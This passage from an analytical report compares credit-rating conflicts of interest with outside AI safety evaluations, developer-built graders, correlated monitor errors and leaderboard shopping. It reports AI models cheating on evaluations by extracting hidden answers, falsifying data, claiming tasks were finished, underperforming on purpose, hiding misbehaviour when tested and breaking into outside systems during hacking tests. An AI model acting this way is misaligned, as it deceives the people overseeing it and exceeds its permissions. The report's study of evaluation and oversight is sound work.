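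The proposal to assign agencies came closest to the Gujarat scheme. In 2010, the Senate approved an amendment under which a board would choose which agency gave each new structured product its first rating, so that arrangers could not shop for a lenient one. In the final Act, Congress asked the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC reported in December 2012, but the United States never adopted the proposal.

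Lucas objects that an agency with guaranteed work and a fixed fee would cut its costs instead of improving its analysis. The Gujarat auditors could have done the same, but the re-checks and bonuses gave them a reason not to. An assignment scheme for ratings would need a similar reward for accuracy, but it may take years to learn from defaults which agency deserved it. Lucas would instead limit an agency's income from issuers to the amount it earns by selling research to investors. Income from issuers is currently about 20 times as large, so the agencies would have to find many more subscribers or shrink.

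### Private ratings held by insurers

Dodd–Frank did not remove ratings from the rules for American insurers, which the states set through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. By 2023, the association had stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities and was proposing to do the same for other asset-backed securities. It still used ratings for corporate debt.

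Some debt that insurers hold has only a private rating, which the agency gives to the borrower and its investors but does not publish. Outsiders cannot compare a private rating with other agencies' opinions or check it later against defaults, so an agency risks less of its public reputation by inflating one. The association's analysts have reported that private ratings tend to be higher than the grades the analysts would have given. This gap alone does not prove inflation, because an agency with better access to the borrower might honestly reach a more favourable view.

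Changing who pays would probably do little to correct any inflation in these ratings. The borrower wants a high rating because it lowers the interest on the loan, and the insurer wants one because it lowers the capital it must hold.

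## AI developers who pay or admit their evaluators

An AI developer that wants an outside opinion on the safety of a model has to choose an evaluator, agree terms with it and decide how much to let it see. A company that wants a bond rating is in much the same position, and the failures of 2007 and 2008 suggest an argument about AI with four premises:

1. The developer pays the evaluator or controls its access to the model.
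2. The evaluator's future work depends on the developer's goodwill.
3. People who rely on the verdict cannot soon check it.
4. If the evaluator is too generous, outsiders will probably not find out, or will find out late.

The conclusion is that evaluators will tend to give verdicts more favourable than their evidence supports. Payment and dependence on goodwill give the evaluator something to gain from leniency (*f* in the inflation condition), while slow checking and late exposure lower the chance that anyone finds out (*q*). But the premises leave out *L*, what the evaluator would lose if exposed, and an evaluator with a lot to lose may stay honest even if all four premises are true. A developer that controls access can also mislead the public without an inflated verdict, by keeping an honest evaluator's findings vague or incomplete.

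### Pay and permission to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms on which outside organisations examine the company's models. Some run their own tests for dangers such as hacking and deception. Others review OpenAI's methods, or try the model on tasks from their own field. OpenAI offers all of them compensation that does not depend on the results, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline it.

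Under its terms, OpenAI pays an evaluator the same whether its report is favorable or unfavorable, so any reward for leniency has to come later. This is an improvement on credit ratings, where an agency could go unpaid if its rating was strict.

OpenAI keeps much more control over publication. Under the contract excerpts it released, evaluators may publish their work for research or education only if OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its reasons for refusing approval.

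In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and their review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone and no other changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

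OpenAI approved text that reflected badly on its model. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, so often that it did not trust its own score for the model. But one published report is weak evidence of how a veto works in general, because the public never sees the reports that a developer blocks. An evaluator who knows about the veto may also soften a draft before submitting it.

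### What a veto does to honest findings

Suppose evaluators complete 100 honest assessments, half of which contain a serious criticism, and developers block publication of half the critical ones. The public sees 75 reports, 25 of them critical. Although no evaluator has inflated a result, a reader who takes these for the whole record will think that one assessment in three found a serious problem, when the true figure is one in two.

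A reader who knew that 100 assessments had been done could work out that the missing 25 were critical, as in the unravelling argument. But if the contract terms are confidential, readers may not know that any are missing. However, OpenAI often summarises outside assessments in the documents it publishes with its models, which makes a missing one easier to notice.

A developer can also leave an evaluator's conclusion intact but remove the evidence for it. Readers then learn that the evaluator thought the risk was low, but not how close the decision was. The evaluator may have no choice about this coarse disclosure.

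Evaluators have begun to bargain for the right to tell readers what the developer removed. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed what the developer Anthropic had written about the dangers of its own models. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, so that readers would know when to be suspicious.

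In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since publishing it could help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about how the company trains or supervises its models, which outsiders could not exploit and might want to know about at once.

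### The embedded pilots

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

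After details of that attack became public, Anthropic said it would admit independent evaluators, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements for four organisations to work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

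| Evaluator | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
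| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. OpenAI also decides whether to grant each request for further access, but Transluce can tell the public what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators.

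The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one of them. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, the public report will leave out the models that readers have most reason to worry about. Even if everything in the report is true, it could give readers too favourable a view of OpenAI.

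Apollo Research negotiated similar protections. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

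Critics complained more about access than about the publication terms. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

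The history of the rating agencies lends some support to Von Arx's argument. Much of the evidence about what people at the agencies knew came from internal emails and former employees, and investigators obtained it only after the collapse. An evaluator who could read staff messages might find such evidence in time to use it. Employees are unlikely to complain through a process that alerts their employer.

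### A dispute over scope

The pilots ran into trouble within weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

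Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. In its announcement, OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" data for the first stage, which could describe a broad or a narrow assessment. Chen's reference to initial access also suggests that more might follow, and the two sides were still negotiating in early December.

If Meinke's description is accurate, the likely harm is a clean report that means very little. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that one of a developer's ten training runs has a serious problem. An evaluator examines one run, chosen at random, with a perfectly accurate test and finds nothing. The chance that any of the ten has a problem falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the developer knows where any problem is and chooses which run to submit, a clean result should not change the reader's estimate at all.

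METR's agreement with OpenAI also covers only one run, but the choice is reasonable because that run is the company's largest of its kind. Similarly, in Celik and Strausz's model of certification, a certifier could reveal everything the seller knew and still leave important facts untested. Public arguments about redaction can distract from this problem, because a developer doesn't need to redact findings that no evaluator was in a position to make.

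### Whether evaluators depend on goodwill

An evaluator that takes no money may still need the developer's goodwill, because it cannot study the developer's internal models without permission. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. They have not finalised the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating for that access while it writes its first report. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

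Evaluators also have very few developers to work with. METR lists five companies with which it has carried out pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Suppose an evaluator divides its work equally among five developers and values its future work at 20, the figure used earlier for a rating agency. It would lose 4 if one developer left, compared with about 1.3 for an agency that lost an average subprime arranger. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that developer by 25 percentage points, leniency is worth 1 to the evaluator, so it gains from being lenient whenever the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the evaluator in this example has the same incentive to be lenient as the first rating agency had, even though it receives no fee.

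A non-profit evaluator would mainly lose the chance to study the most advanced models, rather than money. Its staff want to do that work, and its donors presumably want them to. A developer can reward a friendly evaluator with better access, which also makes the evaluator's work more accurate. Bonsall found a similar combination in bond ratings, where closer ties to issuers seem to have given agencies better information. More access therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent, even though a thorough evaluation requires that access.

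Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of such a sale could influence an evaluator far more than any assessment fee, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it had other priorities. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's pilot with OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work. Goodfire reports its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who want to fix their models, so it has less reason than a certifier to flatter OpenAI in public.

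Apollo's public complaint is the best evidence that evaluators can resist this pressure. Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training methods meant to prevent models from scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), so it had a valuable relationship to protect. It still criticised OpenAI less than a month after the pilot's announcement. But other evaluators might hesitate to do the same after Chen said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during the negotiations, especially if Apollo's access now shrinks.

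### How soon anyone could check a verdict

Some findings about AI models are far easier to check than a bond rating. Once a developer has released a model, other researchers can test its abilities, and METR can freely publish any part of an evaluation that depends only on public information. If an evaluator understated what a released model could do, rival evaluators might prove it wrong within days.

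Outsiders cannot repeat an assessment of how a company trained a model, how its staff use it or whether its monitoring works. Even a test that anyone can repeat may be misleading, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. METR saw signs of this in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. But METR warned that a successor that seemed better behaved might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

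Verdicts about catastrophes are even harder to check. A model with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and an evaluator who had called it safe would then seem to have been right. The rating agencies could compare their grades with decades of bond defaults, although those records were little help in judging mortgage CDOs. AI evaluators have no comparable record, and they could get one only if disasters happened.

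Even a disaster would not reveal whether the evaluator had favored the developer. The evaluator might have made an honest mistake, as the rating agencies said they had about house prices, and the notes that could show otherwise would probably be confidential.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how slowly facts can emerge. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests in which they were supposed to have no internet connection. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

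Anthropic took about seven months to learn of an incident in its own records, and its first deliberate search missed it. Evidence that an evaluator had been too lenient would be harder to find, because neither the evaluator nor the developer would have reason to look for it. But the case also supports outside evaluation, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to share them with METR. If several evaluators work inside the same company, each may also notice where another has been too generous, though this is less likely at OpenAI, where they will study different subjects.

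### Evaluators who refuse payment and publish criticism

METR has gone further than most certifiers to avoid financial conflicts of interest. It relies on donations but, according to its page on a fundraising site, cannot accept any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the leading developers' models, but had never accepted payment from those developers for running evaluations, according to a METR post on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name elizabethbarnes.

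An evaluator funded by donations can still be biased. Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings, which would push the evaluator's verdicts in the opposite direction from a developer's money. METR also has to compete with developers for expensive researchers, so it has to care what its donors think. This report does not claim that donors have biased METR's work.

The October review of Anthropic's risk report is the clearest evidence against the argument from ratings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (roughly, models pursuing aims it did not intend) was low. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for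 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did a certifier's job by correcting a favourable impression that the developer's own selection of evidence had created.

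Anthropic had the power to veto all this, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusions. In the November review, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

Apollo Research has also published unwelcome findings about models from both developers. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and pretended to have finished tasks, and that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed in tests.

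This evidence has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic chose to submit to the review, and a developer that expected a much worse verdict might not have done so. METR's overall judgments on catastrophic risk have been reassuring in both Anthropic reviews and in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those judgments may be correct, but an evaluator that freely criticised a developer's reasoning and was lenient in its final verdict would produce similar reports.

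No one has shown that an outside evaluator inflated a verdict on an AI model. There is nothing comparable to the gap that Griffin and Tang found between a rating agency's model and its published ratings, or to the admissions that S&P and Moody's made when they settled with the US government. But nobody has run a test like the one in Gujarat, in which independent teams repeated the auditors' measurements, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that evaluators are honest. The evidence of restricted access and control over publication is much stronger, because the evaluators and OpenAI have described the restrictions themselves.

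### How evaluators differ from rating agencies

Several of the facts that made inflation profitable for the agencies do not hold for AI evaluators, or hold in a different form.

| | Mortgage ratings around 2006 | Outside AI evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Issuers' fees, typically due only if the agency issued the rating | Often donations; OpenAI's payments do not depend on results |
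| Clients | A dozen arrangers with 80 per cent of subprime deals | A handful of developers |
| What a strict verdict puts at risk | The fee and future deals | Mainly future access |
| Evidence against which to check verdicts | Defaults, often years later | Public tests of released models; almost nothing on catastrophes |
| Form of the verdict | A letter on a common scale | A written report with reasons |

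The form of a METR report may protect the public more than it appears to. Unlike a bond rating, the report has no grade for a developer to aim at, and readers can see which parts of its reasoning are weak. But few people will read a long technical report, and a developer can still quote a reassuring sentence and leave out the rest.

The difference in funding is a weaker safeguard than it looks. An AI evaluator can test a released model without the developer's help, much as rating agencies could publish unsolicited ratings of corporate bonds. But testing an internal model requires the developer's cooperation, just as rating mortgage securities required the arrangers' data. Regardless of who pays their staff, evaluators will depend more on developers' permission as they turn to training and internal use, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise.

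Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. That last condition has no close parallel in bond ratings, because a poor rating immediately cost the issuer money. A developer can publish a critical report and carry on as before, so it has less reason than a bond issuer had to seek a lenient verdict. A rule that attached consequences to the verdict would make evaluation more useful, but would also increase the temptation to inflate verdicts.

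### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

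On this timetable, the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to know what standards the auditors will apply. An issuer in 2006 would have welcomed this arrangement, although an AI company cannot yet tell which auditor will be the most lenient. The companies will probably also pay the auditors, and commercial audit firms may be more willing to accept payment than METR or Transluce. The premise about payment, only partly true of today's evaluators, would then be true of the auditors.

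The accord may also create a weak form of regulatory licence, because a company that has promised to hire an auditor needs one whether or not the public learns anything from the audit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the embedded pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. OpenAI can therefore claim credit for a pilot that Apollo considers too narrow. According to Faisal, OpenAI also points to outside evaluators when it argues against government-led oversight, so the pilots are useful to it before any evaluator has published a report.

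## AI developers who build the tests and graders

An AI developer can assess its model without hiring an evaluator. It can write the tests itself, have another AI model grade the answers, or test its model on an outside benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models.

A developer that writes its own tests is like a seller vouching for its own goods. It decides what to test, how to score the results and which of them to publish, so readers cannot tell how much is missing, which is the problem Milgrom described. An automated grader built on the developer's model, or on a related one, is more like a second rating agency that relies on the first one's data and methods. Its agreement adds little evidence, and its scores can be too favourable without anyone intending it. A developer that funds an outside benchmark has the same conflict of interest as an issuer that pays for its rating.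 If it can also try the benchmark repeatedly and publish only its best score, it is doing what issuers do when they shop for ratings.

### One test, three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR gave the model software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The cheating that made METR distrust its own score included extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon under three rules:

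| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

A developer that had run the test itself could have published any one of these figures without saying anything false. It might have chosen 270 hours to advertise the model's abilities, or 11 hours to reassure a regulator that the model was not dangerous. METR avoided the problem by publishing all three and explaining the rules.

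OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a milder example. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts.

Test results also depend on how much effort goes into the test. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million in its hacking tests, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous skill could therefore stop the test early. Bond issuers always wanted a higher rating, but a developer may want a high score on one test and a low score on another, so readers cannot correct for its bias by adjusting every result in the same direction.

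### How an automated grader works

An automated grader is usually a language model with written instructions. Some graders score an answer on a scale, and others choose the better of two. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies a third method, which breaks the standard for a good answer into yes-or-no criteria. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and a criterion such as "the sentence is all in lowercase", and returns true or false. A program then combines the verdicts into a score, often giving some criteria more weight than others.

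Developers use automated graders because human graders are slow and expensive. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different grading criteria. Developers also use graders' scores to train models, and a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, much as arrangers designed deals to fit the agencies' rating software.

### Graders that favour their own relatives

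A grader that gives its own answers high marks may have written better answers. To allow for this, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the marks each model gave its own answers with the marks it gave other models' answers that people had scored equally. Three trained people scored each of the 5,364 answers, which came from nine models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their own answers more generously, and they also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers lower.

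Pombal and his co-authors used criteria that a program could check, so that they did not have to rely on human opinion. Twelve models wrote answers and graded one another's. On a programming test with 5,685 checks, the researchers measured how often each grader passed code that had failed. GPT-5 did this about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models.

One possible reason is that GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its mistakes are harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code 7 to 15 times as often in the three hardest groups. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on this test, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its grader was highly accurate, even though the grader's few mistakes strongly favoured the developer's own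 model.

The bias was much weaker on a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, where only two of the twelve graders clearly favoured themselves. No program can check the HealthBench criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. Self-preference is common but varies by grader and task, so a developer has to measure it for each.

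A developer cannot avoid the bias by using a different model from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers. The judges saw each pair in both orders and made 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own answers. On average, a family's answers received about 55 per cent support from the judge in the same family and 48 per cent from the other judges. The gap ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for people's opinions of the answers.

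Familiarity may explain much of this. Language models work by predicting text, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict answers from their own family much more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61 per cent, though that does not prove that familiarity caused it. In 55 per cent of cases, a judge also picked a different winner when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The judges were older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

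An AI judge can also favour a model from a different family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges on questions with known answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

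A biased grader earns no fee and has no client to keep, so the excess in its scores is closer to unintentional error than to rating inflation. But a developer does inflate its score if it knows that its grader gives its own model four extra points and publishes the result without correcting for them.

### When the model and its checker miss the same fault

A grader with no favourites can still be nearly useless if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of the faults in its own work and a checker also misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

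> Chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 10 per cent, the second term is 0.09ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both miss | Share of the model's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
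| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In every row, the checker catches 90 per cent of all faults, so a developer that tested it on a random sample of faults would get the same figure each time. The developer would not learn that, at a correlation of 0.6, the checker catches barely a third of the faults the model misses. Similarly, mortgage CDOs failed because the agencies underestimated how often tranches would fail together.

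Correlations this high do occur. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

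Kohli converts the average correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges, that number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the number above about 2.6. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, but people disagree on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. However, a different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave almost the same result.

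A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

A checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and his co-authors tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent within a family), and with another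 kind of classifier it was slightly higher.

The formula helps to explain this. If both miss rates are 10 per cent, reducing the correlation from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the share of faults that both miss from 6.4 to 5.5 per cent. Halving the checker's own miss rate and keeping the correlation at 0.6 lowers it to 4.4 per cent. A developer may therefore do better with an accurate checker from the same family than with a mediocre one from another family. However, accuracy and correlation tend to rise together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

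Adding more checkers with the same weakness soon brings little further benefit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a model from reliability engineering in which some misses have a shared cause and the rest are independent. Under its formulas, if each checker misses 10 per cent of faults and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the shared cause hides 6.25 per cent of all faults. Adding a second checker reduces the undetected faults from 10 to 6.4 per cent, but no number of similar checkers can reduce them below 6.25 per cent.

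These failures can happen without dishonesty. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can pick up the same misconceptions. If a model writes faulty code because it misinterprets the task, a checker that misinterprets it in the same way will approve the code. Errors can also coincide without a common source, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Changing who pays for the checker would not prevent these shared errors.

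### A leaderboard that allows many tries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. Arena converts millions of these votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

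To find out how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation they ran, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere the paper gives the gain as about 50 points for 20 versions.

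Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had nothing to do with real results. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. Its policy on unreleased models, it said, had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

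Arena is right about the simulation, but its point about the margin of error does not answer the criticism, because a company that chooses its best score benefits from random variation. The copies' scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The best-of-*n* arithmetic for rating shopping implies that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's lower figure of 11 points assumes more votes and a smaller margin, but it could still move a model up a few places.

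Arena also argued that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true if people will use the same version that wins the votes, and if that version is better in ways other than winning votes. Llama 4 did not meet at least the first condition. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version the public could download.

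Arena has changed its rules several times since. In May 2025, the company, then called LMArena, began to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, applies a similar label to any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many versions were tested. A developer that wants a score before the public launch must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released model differs.

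New votes are a sensible way to correct for luck, because a version that won by chance should do worse when people vote again. But if Arena combines them with the old votes, the advantage shrinks only gradually. An 11-point gain from 3,000 old votes would still be almost 7 points after 2,000 new ones.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every version, including those that developers never release, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's more recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private versions, whose results go only to the developer, so readers still cannot count the failed attempts behind a published score. According to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra, the developers on the leaderboard also pay Arena for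 private tests. That would give Arena a reason to keep these customers happy, though nobody has shown that payment changed a ranking.

### Who owned FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0 per cent. The public did not yet know how closely OpenAI was involved in the benchmark.

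In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch withheld. A non-disclosure agreement had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding earlier. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and according to a LessWrong post cited by The Decoder, they did not know about OpenAI's role. Some people were angry, and Fortune ran an article headlined *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

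Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the questions OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI could have benefited from the answers without training a model on them, because a developer with the answers can score every version of a model and every way of running it, and then announce the best result.

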